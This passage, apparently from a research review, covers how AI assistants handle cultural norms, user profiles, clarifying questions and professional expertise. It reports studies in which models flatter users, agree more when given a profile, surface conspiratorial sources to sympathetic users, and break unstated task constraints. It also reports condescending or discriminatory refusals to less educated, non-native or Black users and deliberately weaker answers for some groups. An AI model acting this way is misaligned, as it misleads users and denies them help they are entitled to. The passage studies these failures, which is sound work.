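One situation concerned a Brazilian host who offers coffee late in the day. Among Brazilian participants, 80% thought it appropriate to accept, but only 20% would accept themselves. An assistant that inferred what each participant wanted to do from this norm would be wrong about most of them, even if it had the norm right.

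Borah and colleagues connect the disagreement among local raters to earlier psychological research, which found that people see more variety in their own group than in others. Local people may know exceptions to a custom that outsiders don't. If so, a company that asks foreigners to rate answers about Brazil could get very consistent ratings but learn little about Brazilians from them.

The figures for single situations are rough because, if the judgments were evenly spread, each question about each situation had only six or seven answers per country. Small groups also tend to show high agreement by chance. If five people each toss a coin, the more common side accounts for 69% of the tosses on average. This effect raises all the agreement figures, but it would explain the gap between home and abroad only if the groups differed in size.

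When the researchers put the same questions to the models, GPT-5.4-mini chose the majority's answer most often. Its uncertainty also best reflected which situations divided people, but the correlation was only 0.24. Telling the models to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender did not reliably help. It brought OLMo's and Qwen's answers closer to the rates at which people chose each option, moved DeepSeek's further away and made little difference to Mistral's. According to the study's text, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse with this instruction, but the study's table shows an improvement.

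The survey also casts doubt on the ranking of the models. Mistral almost never chose the preference in the main test, but it did so 43% of the time when asked what it would personally do. OLMo chose the customary action in 42% of such cases when that action was listed first and in 88% when it was listed second. The main test randomised the order of the options, which prevents order from consistently favouring one action, but individual choices could still depend on it.

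PACT also allows only two responses, whereas a real assistant could suggest asking the host whether to start. It uses English throughout, treats countries as cultures, and relies on preferences that a model made up. The human disagreement is therefore better evidence about how assistants should behave than any one model's score.

### How a model can blur cultures and still enforce their norms

The models tested by Eriksson and colleagues underestimated the differences between societies. One might expect such models to treat everyone alike rather than hold people to local customs.

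An example with invented numbers shows how both errors can occur together. Suppose 70% of guests in one country would wait for the host before eating, and 30% would in another. A model estimates 59% and 41%, a gap of 18 points instead of 40. If it then gives each guest the more likely answer for their country, it tells every guest in the first to wait and every guest in the second to start. It has underestimated the difference between the countries and also given the wrong advice to 30% of guests in each.

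The wording of a norm can make this worse. PACT gives the model a description of the custom, so the model can enforce it without knowing anything about the country. A sentence such as "guests wait for the host" doesn't show how many people do so, or how much anyone minds if they don't. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it is a conjecture because the two studies tested different models.

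Borah and colleagues list several cases of over-enforcement. In a scene on an Argentine bus, 73% of people would keep their seat for comfort rather than offer it, but none of the models chose that. For a dinner in Singapore, 80% of people would arrive without a gift, but only 20% of the models' answers chose that option. The researchers picked these cases because they were mismatches, so the examples don't show how common over-enforcement is.

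### How much does a group reveal about a person?

Suppose a scale measures how bluntly people like to criticise a superior, again with invented numbers. Group averages vary around the worldwide average with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Individuals vary around their own group's average with a variance of 4. For an assistant that knows nothing about a user, the total variance is therefore 5.

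If the assistant learns the user's group, and knows that group's average perfectly, the variance falls to 4. This removes only a fifth of the uncertainty. If the user instead says how blunt he wants to be, and his statement has an error variance of 1, the remaining variance is

1 / (1/5 + 1/1) = 5/6, or about 0.83,

assuming that all the quantities follow bell curves. The square root of the variance gives a typical size for the assistant's error.

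| What the assistant knows | Remaining variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.00 | 2.24 |
| The user's group | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| One statement by the user | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| The group and the statement | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Once the user has spoken, knowing his group adds almost no information about what he wants. That is a reason not to guess at his identity, apart from the harm a wrong guess can do.

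The assistant must also estimate the group's average. If it knows the exact preferences of n members, the best estimate gives those members' average a weight of n/(n + 4) and the worldwide average the rest. The weight on the members' average is one half when n is 4 and 90% when n is 36. For an entirely unfamiliar population, n is zero, so the assistant can only use its estimate of the worldwide average, which in practice reflects its annotators' preferences.

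These results depend on the variances. If the variance were 4 between groups and 1 within them, knowing a person's group would remove four fifths of the uncertainty. Tax law is an extreme case because each country applies the same rules to everyone in the same circumstances. For subjective judgments, Hu and Collier's estimate of under 10% suggests that knowing a person's group may remove even less uncertainty than the one fifth in the earlier example.

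The precision of the statement matters too. If its error variance were 20, it would leave a variance of 4, no better than knowing the group. "I value honesty" might be that vague about whether to contradict a boss in a meeting. The assistant would learn much more by asking directly about the meeting.

### When is a question worth asking?

Questions take time and can be irritating, so an assistant shouldn't ask about everything it doesn't know. The idea of weighing a question's cost against its benefit is much older than language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Eric Horvitz's design principles for interactive systems, which include using dialogue "to resolve key uncertainties" with an eye to its cost. In its simplest form, the rule is to ask when

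chance of being wrong × loss if wrong > cost of the question.

Suppose the worker wants a note telling his superior that a meeting invitation gives the wrong room. The assistant estimates a 40% chance that he will dislike the tone it plans to use. If he does, he will spend a minute getting it changed. The expected loss is 0.4 minutes, which is less than the half minute he would take to answer a question about tone, so the assistant should write the note without asking.

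Now suppose the assistant can send email itself, and the worker asks it to tell his superior that the figures in a client presentation are wrong. The assistant is 90% confident that the worker wants a private and tentative message, but the wrong approach could do lasting damage, which he would work ten hours to avoid. The expected loss from not asking is 0.1 × 600 = 60 minutes, and asking takes only half a minute, so the assistant should ask. An assistant that asked only when its confidence fell below, say, 70% would get both cases wrong.

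*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) gives a more general version of the rule. The assistant considers each answer the user might give, works out the best action after each, and averages the results. The question is worth asking if this average exceeds the expected result of acting immediately by enough to outweigh the burden of asking. A question therefore has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. Asking whether the worker wants to raise the error privately or in writing would change the message, while asking his nationality would probably change little.

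Users can also answer carelessly or misunderstand the question. *CAPTURE* (2026) models this for a choice between two options, assuming that the user's answer is equally likely to be wrong whichever option is right. The assistant should then ask only if relying on the answer lowers the chance of error enough that the expected loss avoided exceeds the burden of asking. If the worker's answers are wrong 4% of the time, asking in the email case lowers the chance of error from 10% to 4% and avoids an expected loss of (0.10 − 0.04) × 600 = 36 minutes, so the question is still worthwhile.

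How much a question disrupts the user also depends on when the assistant asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their task. A question asked before the assistant starts may disrupt the worker much less than one that arrives during his client meeting.

Nor does a clear answer from the user protect people outside the conversation, such as the daughter whose parent wants to stop her wedding.

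### Do models ask when they should?

A model has good reason to ask which country a user means when the question is about law or public services, because the rules depend on the country and a mistake can be expensive. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short requests, in English and in Chinese, that covered topics such as unemployment insurance and didn't name a country. With no further instructions, the American models gave an answer specific to China for 43% of the Chinese requests and 0.4% of the English ones. For the Chinese models, the figures were 62% and 8%. When told to give a single answer, the seven models overall assumed American rules for 74.5% of the English requests and Chinese rules for 53.3% of the Chinese ones.

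A Chinese speaker in Germany could therefore receive fluent advice about the wrong country's benefits. Many of the other responses compared several countries or stayed general, which avoids the mistake but may not help much. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location or stating at the start which country the answer covers. Stating the assumption is quicker for the user than answering a question, and it reduces the likely loss if the user notices it. The requests were bare phrases, but real users often reveal more about where they live.

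Models also seem to ask too little about personal preferences. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models with simulated users who had hidden preferences about explanations, such as how much jargon or reassurance they wanted. The models had up to five turns to ask about these preferences, but asked 1.42 questions on average. In 29.0% of cases, attempts to personalise the answer made it fit the user worse than a generic answer. The simulated users answered truthfully but volunteered nothing, which makes questions more useful than they would be with users who volunteer their preferences.

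Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied which replies people prefer when a user's earlier preference may no longer hold. For instance, a user who once said she liked savoury food later mentions exploring local bakeries. The researchers showed people 500 such dialogues in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. People chose a reply that simply acted on the earlier preference 90% of the time when that preference was clear, but only 8.5% of the time when it had become uncertain. In the uncertain cases, they chose a reply that asked or checked 55% of the time and one that kept several options open 27% of the time.

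Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, then wrote their own replies. When a preference was uncertain, an average of only 37% of replies mainly asked, checked or kept options open. GPT-5.4 did best, at 62%. Across all eight models, 59% of replies mainly acted on the old preference. Errors were somewhat more common in Hindi and Indonesian than in English, Spanish and Portuguese, so users the models already serve less well may also get fewer useful questions.

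The scoring probably makes the models look worse than they are. It counts only the main strategy in each reply, and many replies that acted on the old preference also contained a question or a hedge. Suggesting a savoury pastry and asking whether the user would now like something sweet is reasonable when a mistake would do so little harm. The benchmark does not vary the stakes, so it can't show whether models ask more when errors are more serious.

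When the preference was uncertain, the models were given four candidate replies, two of them suitable, and picked a suitable one 82% of the time. When told which strategy to use, they followed it in 95% of cases, but they mostly failed to choose it without help.

One obstacle is that models don't always detect their own uncertainty. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) had models identify a target and allowed them to ask for clarification. GPT-5-mini asked in 13% of cases and Qwen-72B in 24%. Their confidence was only slightly lower when they asked, and just 42% of Qwen's questions were relevant to the task. An assistant that overestimates its chance of being right will ask too rarely, even if it applies the rule correctly.

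Unstated limits are especially easy to miss because breaking them doesn't stop the work. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave five models 48 computer tasks and left out or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints on what the model was allowed to do. When the constraints were unclear, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. The researchers estimated that answering the models' own questions would rescue some unfinished tasks but prevent few of the violations. These were technical tasks such as setting file permissions, but social norms are often unstated constraints too. An assistant could send the worker's email with a copy to the superior's own boss, and nothing would prompt it to ask whether that was acceptable.

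Simple instructions have not fixed the problem. Dey and colleagues tried explaining the strategies, supplying worked examples and having the models reason first. These methods often led the models to be more cautious everywhere, which improved their replies when preferences were uncertain but worsened them when preferences were clear. Training worked better. In four small open models, 55.5% of replies were suitable after ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with 65.5% when the models were rewarded for matching people's choice of strategy.

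Dong and colleagues instead had models calculate the value of each question before asking it. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. The researchers chose how much each outcome was worth, for example by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. An assistant helping the worker in Japan would have to estimate how much a badly judged email could harm him, which depends on the same local norms it is unsure about.

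## What can go wrong when a model adapts to who it thinks the user is?

An assistant that doesn't ask users about themselves can still guess, using a stored profile, earlier conversations, or just a dialect and a few grammatical mistakes. A wrong guess can make the answer worse, and even a correct one can do harm if the assistant uses it to tell users what they want to hear.

### What agreement does to people

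Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human respondents did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of cases when given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one example described by the news site The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

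Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight rounds of chat discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. People who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma.

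Participants also rated the agreeable answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return. The "dependence" in the title refers to this stated intention after a single session, not to long-term use. Whether the tone was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how people judged themselves, so a developer can't fix the problem by changing only the tone.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves. The Reddit verdicts also reflect one population's norms, although crowdworkers' judgments gave similar results. Reddit users might blame a man for consulting his parents before accepting a job abroad, even though his own community would expect him to. Agreeing with him might then be more accurate than the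 forum's verdict. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that unearned agreement does harm than it does about how often agreement is unearned outside the United States.

### What a profile adds

Cheng and colleagues' models had no information about the user beyond the conversation. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave models more in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, condensed each student's history into a memory profile, and asked five models for advice about ten situations in which Reddit users had blamed the poster. With the profile, the share of replies that found no fault with the user rose by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which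 may account for part of the increase.

A stricter measure gives a smaller effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and counted a reply as inappropriate agreement only if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Placing the matching user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, while a different user's profile had little effect. The increase with the matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This was a stress test in which the researchers designed each message to tempt a model into agreeing with that particular user.

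They also looked for causes in training and found that human ratings were a weaker cause than many people had assumed. In Anthropic's early data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and much of the preference for agreement was for claims that deserved agreement. In Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, the two figures were almost equal.

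Written grading criteria can also reward agreement. When the researchers asked Claude to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained to promote social harmony agreed inappropriately 4 percentage points more often than one trained to suppress it. The researchers had picked social harmony and 19 other values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Still, a company that tries to teach an assistant the manners of a Japanese office could also teach it to leave the user's mistakes uncorrected.

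### Telling deference from sycophancy

Deference and sycophancy both change an answer to suit the user, so measuring how far the answer moved can't distinguish them. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scored how far replies drifted towards the user's preferences, with 100 meaning no drift. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 55.1 to 0.9 when it received a profile. The drop shows that the profile had a large effect, but not whether each change was bad. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of responses switched to the opposite side. This result is more telling, because if a question has a factual answer, the two responses can't both be right.

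A useful test is whether the user would endorse the change if she knew why the assistant made it. The worker in Japan would probably accept "I phrased this as a question because you said your boss hates public correction." But someone who asks whether she treated her sister badly would probably not accept "I said you were right because people like hearing that," since she wanted a judgment of her behaviour and what people like hearing is irrelevant to that.

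Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for this test, because users give them without knowing why the model answered as it did. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the agreeable models "objective" or "fair". A model's explanation may not be reliable either, since it can give a respectable reason that didn't influence the answer. Developers can check by removing a cue, such as the user's religion, and seeing whether the answer changes.

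Endorsement also isn't enough in every case. A user may be glad to have a false belief confirmed, and the parent planning to stop a wedding may endorse every change that helps, even if it harms the daughter. The floor still has to cover facts and third parties. The user's endorsement can settle much more about values than about facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly grade religious and value-based claims in a separate category instead of as true or false. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, also separates agreeing with a false fact from agreeing with an exaggerated value claim.

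### Stereotypes from dialect and conversation

A user may reveal a group identity without meaning to. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) showed that features of African American English were enough to trigger negative associations in language models. Training had removed much of the open prejudice but not the prejudice triggered by dialect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked African Americans with words such as "brilliant" when race was explicit, but with words such as "lazy" when only the dialect suggested it.

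In a later paper, *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared users who stated their identity with users whose request sounded like a dialect. In two open models, stating that the user was Black made refusals more common. An imitation of African American English made refusals less common but made answers on sensitive subjects more negative in tone. The imitation was a single line of instructions, so the result may not hold for people who actually speak the dialect. Haq and Saldías also cite evidence that reward models tend to score African American English lower, which could carry the bias into an assistant's training.

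The evidence that models infer a user's group from ordinary conversation is weaker. Kearney and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that the way users wrote affected two models' answers on medicine, salaries and politically charged facts. For instance, both models gave more liberal answers to factual questions from women than from men.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated that test to measure how large the differences were. They added questions to the end of real conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment and gave them to three open models. Where groups differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest groups' recommended salaries was about $360 on average and $571 at most. On the other subjects, at most 2.5 answers in 50 differed. Recommended salaries varied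 far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000.

The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's background did. A larger model, Kimi K2.6, was also poor at guessing who the user was, and did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. For most users, then, the risk that an irrelevant topic changes the advice in a single chat may be greater than the risk that the model has correctly guessed their ethnicity. Someone who has just discussed travel could be told to ask for a different salary than someone who has discussed job hunting.

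Models can infer more about a user from a longer history. In Jain and colleagues' study, students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases after two weeks of use, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

An explicit profile removes the need to guess who the user is, but it can narrow advice along stereotyped lines. Wang and colleagues asked models 100 open-ended questions on behalf of 50 invented people and compiled the options that would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options without a profile and 34% with one. The options it left out when given a profile depended partly on the person's gender, age and physical health. The drop overstates the loss because a shorter list can be easier to use, but brevity alone doesn't explain why men and women lost different options.

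### Worse answers for some users

Adaptation can also worsen answers that should be the same for everyone. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. They asked the questions with and without a short biography describing the user's education, English proficiency or country. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they received no biography. Accuracy fell most for users who were both.

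In one study, Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. Its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language 44% of the time. In one refusal, Claude called a question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It also withheld answers about subjects such as nuclear power, female health and Judaism from less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions for other users.

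The biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves that way. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on current frontier models, so it is unclear whether they still do this. The closest recent evidence is in *Lost in Translation*, where Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) examined how users write rather than what they say about themselves. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Aspects of fluency, such as spelling and vocabulary, were scored on a four-point scale, and answer quality on a five-point scale. For each one-point drop in an aspect of fluency, answer quality fell by 0.04 to 0.14 points. For comparison, making a model ten times larger raised quality by about 0.21 points.

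This gap may come mostly from how the requests were written rather than from prejudice. The study's measure of fluency included how fully the writer developed the request, and a vague request gives any reader less to work with. The models also rarely reproduced users' spelling mistakes, but they tended to give poorly organised answers to poorly organised requests. This is a bad adaptation in a writing task, where someone may be using the assistant to make up for weak English. Such a user probably wouldn't approve of the change if she knew the reason for it.

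### Separate information worlds

If an assistant chooses facts or sources to suit a user's politics, two people can ask the same question and learn different things. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested this with six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model answered five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. Each question had its own fixed set of ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar varied only a short memory about the user.

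A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. Many users would presumably want this. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the sources to the right, by as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers would. The models' sources leaned left without any memory, so this shift brought them closer to balance on average. A memory that the user was a Democrat had no significant effect.

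The most worrying result involved a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article with the false or conspiratorial claim in 54% of answers to this user, up from 24% with no memory. Across all six models the increase was 6.3 percentage points, and the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. A user already inclined to believe a false claim has the most to lose if the assistant presents it uncritically. However, an answer can cite an article to correct it, and a user with that theory may well want to see what its supporters say.

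When a model adapts to a user's politics, it may change what it emphasizes more than the facts it gives. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to invented voters and found that answers to Republicans focused more on economic results, while answers to a scientific question about climate change varied least across voters. Jain and colleagues had students rate explanations of policy on issues such as immigration and taxes. Conversation history brought the explanations closer to the students' views only when the model had guessed those views correctly. Better guesses about users could therefore make this problem worse.

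### The data it takes

To adapt a model to individuals, a company has to collect and keep information about them. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's whole web search history, and that Meta's AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram. They also cite a study in which people tried models trained on their own social media data, and many called the result creepy or invasive.

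A model may bring up personal information where it isn't relevant. Wang and colleagues' profiles covered marital status, finances and mental health, and their models often included these details in answers that didn't need them. On a scale where 100 means no unnecessary references, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12 when it had a profile. A father planning a wedding budget with his family around the screen may not want the assistant to mention his depression. Stored guesses are also risky. If someone asks about an event his government denies, the assistant may answer accurately, but a record that marks him as a probable dissident could endanger him if officials obtained it.

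Wang and colleagues recommend getting users' consent, collecting as little data as possible, telling users when the assistant draws on their profile, and letting them delete it. Collecting less data need not reduce accuracy much. In the earlier example about blunt criticism, one statement from the user reduced uncertainty far more than knowing his group did. The assistant can ask how direct a message should be, use the answer, and store nothing.

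### Gains, and where to set the bounds

Personalisation also has attractions. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) describes uses in teaching and healthcare, where a system can combine medical knowledge with a patient's circumstances, though it warns that medical uses need rigorous validation. Dey and colleagues found that people also like having an assistant act on a clearly stated preference.

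Liking an answer is weak evidence of benefiting from it. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants preferred the answers that made them less willing to make amends. Wang and colleagues asked people how useful they found personalised answers and found no consistent relationship between those ratings and how much the model's behaviour changed. Studies that measure whether people learn more, recover faster or handle a conflict better would be more convincing than either result.

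To keep the benefits of personalisation, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personalisation within bounds* that national or international rules set the outer limits, organisations set narrower ones, and users personalise the model within both. This suits the nurse, whose hospital can permit terse answers for all its staff without letting any of them remove dosage information. It does less to prevent adaptation that users didn't request. A company can silently guess that a user is poorly educated and give her a simpler, less accurate answer without breaking any limit on content.

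Developers can also control when the model sees a profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding it when a task calls for factual correction, but this would sometimes remove information the answer needs, such as the fact that the user is a nurse. Wang and colleagues instead had models consider, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had both a profile and past conversations, this raised its score for avoiding unnecessary references to them from 16 to 91. But the share of useful options it mentioned rose only from 31% to 39%, compared with 83% when it knew nothing about the user.

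## Are professions and age groups different from cultures?

A nurse's preference for terse answers partly reflects what she knows. She has trained to calculate doses and can lose her licence if she harms a patient, so an assistant has some reason to trust her view of what an answer can leave out. People who work in a Japanese office aren't formally tested on how to contradict a superior, but they do know how their colleagues react. A 13-year-old may not yet judge danger well enough for his own wishes to decide which risks he takes.

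### Professionals and lay people

A model shaped by lay annotators may judge answers more like lay people than like professionals. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of answers to 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people for each field chose the better answers, as did a language model. The model agreed with the lay people 80% of the time in both fields, but with the dietitians only 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. The psychologists worried that very detailed answers could confuse people or encourage them to diagnose themselves.

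These figures compare each group with the model, not the groups with each other. When there are only two options, psychologists and lay people could agree on as few as 44% of the choices or as many as 84%, and the figures would be the same.

Other studies suggest that experts and lay readers notice different things. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), lay readers preferred model-written explanations that scored lower on experts' measures of good health communication. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers to patients' questions. Lay readers tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. However, they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate.

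*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared communication experts, crowdworkers and models as judges of 200 supportive conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, median agreement across 21 aspects of empathy was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and a model. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts less. Even the experts barely agreed on some aspects, scoring as low as 0.11, so a company can't assume that hiring specialists will give it a clear standard.

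*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) found that therapists and lay people had similar tastes in answers to mental health questions. In the study, 150 American adults and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to real questions from a public forum. Both groups generally rated language models' answers above those written by therapists, and the therapists also found the models' answers more professionally acceptable. Yet about three quarters of the lay participants would rather seek help from a human therapist, and only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a model even for general information.

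The evidence from law covers laypeople but not lawyers. Participants in *Objection Overruled!* (2024) were more willing to act on a model's advice than on lawyers' advice when they didn't know the source. Simpler language can't explain this, because the model's advice scored as more complex. Lawyers often hedge and warn against certainty, which may have put people off. If so, lay annotators could teach an assistant to sound more certain than the law justifies.

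Still, a company need not always follow the experts. Although a dietitian is a better judge of whether a diet is safe for someone with kidney disease, the patient knows better whether he understood the explanation.

### How far physicians agree

Developers can also ask professionals to write the criteria for a good answer. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, a medical benchmark it released in 2025 with the help of 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the benchmark contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own physician-written scoring criteria.

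*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by physicians of whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Answers passed 77% of the time overall, so two physicians who passed answers at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. HealthBench's developers calculated agreement differently and put it at 55–75%. They also found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

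Little of the disagreement came from some doctors being stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%, while the rest depended on the particular case or was noise. When a conversation lacked important context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement rose by a factor of 2.55, which would raise a 20% chance to 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty did not raise the odds. Missing context explained only about 3% of the total variation, but an assistant can ask for missing facts such as the patient's weight or kidney function. Facts like these would not settle a disagreement about whether a subordinate should speak up in a meeting.

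HealthBench Professional, a successor from April 2026, covers clinicians' own work, including consultations, documentation and research. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* describes its physician-written conversations and several levels of physician scoring. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored doctors who had unlimited time and internet access. The assistant may therefore know more pharmacology than the nurse, which weakens one argument for deferring to her. But she can see the patient, and she is the one who must answer for a mistake.

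### When the norm is an organisation's past practice

Professionals usually work in organisations, whose habits of judgment may show in past decisions without being written in any rulebook. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, estimated how much weight an organisation had given to each factor in its decisions. They then had language models decide the same cases, estimated the models' weights in the same way and compared the two patterns. A score of 1 means the patterns match, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they tend to oppose each other.

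Ten models scored from −0.21 to 0.84 on how closely their weighting of factors matched that of the European Court of Human Rights in 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial. Models that matched the court's weights more closely also predicted its rulings more accurately (r = 0.85). Describing those weights in the prompt greatly helped some of the worst-matched models, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 0.68.

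The results were different for historical German decisions on consumer credit. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. Half of the applicants in the test were good risks, so approving everyone, approving no one or tossing a coin would each be right about half the time. All five models scored between 44% and 54%, compared with 71.5% for a simple statistical model, so their similar accuracy mainly shows that none of them could do the task. In the court cases, where some models did much better, accuracy was a good guide to whether a model shared the court's priorities.

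The credit decisions also show that an organisation's experience isn't always knowledge. The lender had given weight to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status, so an assistant that copied it perfectly would have copied its prejudices too. When Weller and Barkett described the lender's weights to the models, the models relied more on legitimate factors such as the state of an applicant's bank account. Four of the five relied less on foreign-worker status, and none relied on it more. The models may have resisted discrimination because of their training, or they may just have been bad at adopting the policy.

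### The nurse who can't prove it

Wang, Keedy and colleagues recruited their therapists through mailing lists and referrals because public recruitment platforms couldn't reliably check credentials. An assistant has even less information for checking a user's claim that she is a nurse.

The wording of a question is a weak clue to the asker's expertise. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) contrasts the long, technical questions in medical exams with patients' questions, which are often short, use everyday words and lack clinical context. But a busy nurse's question may be as short as a patient's, and an assistant that judged expertise by vocabulary would probably also misjudge nurses writing in a second language.

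The risk of believing a false claim depends on the drug. Suppose that 20,000 people say they are nurses and ask for a drug's dose without warnings, and that 95% are telling the truth. If leaving out a warning saves each real nurse five seconds, together they save about 26 hours. If the warning would have prevented a serious error for one in 1,000 of the 1,000 who are not nurses, one person is seriously harmed. For a drug with a narrow margin of safety, preventing that harm is well worth 26 hours of reading. For a mild skin cream, the chance of serious harm might be thousands of times lower, so the assistant could reasonably take the user's word.

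OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians avoids the problem by verifying its users, but The Decoder reports that it is open only to certain American professionals, including nurses with advanced clinical qualifications. Many ward nurses, and all nurses outside the United States, must use the general product unless their employer vouches for them. In the general product, the assistant can ask about the patient instead of the user. A nurse will usually know the patient's weight and kidney function, and these details improve the answer even if the user is not a nurse.

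### Protecting teenagers from their own choices

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to set clear expectations. The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexualised roleplay, drugs, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

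These principles reflect what adults think teenagers need, which may differ from what teenagers expect of one another. An assistant that follows them is doing nearly the opposite of deferring, because it uses a person's group as a reason to override his wishes. OpenAI justifies its restrictions by saying that teenagers differ from adults in risk perception, impulse control, susceptibility to peers and emotional regulation. Those differences are a reason to limit a 15-year-old's say over dangerous dieting, but not over how bluntly the assistant criticises his essay.

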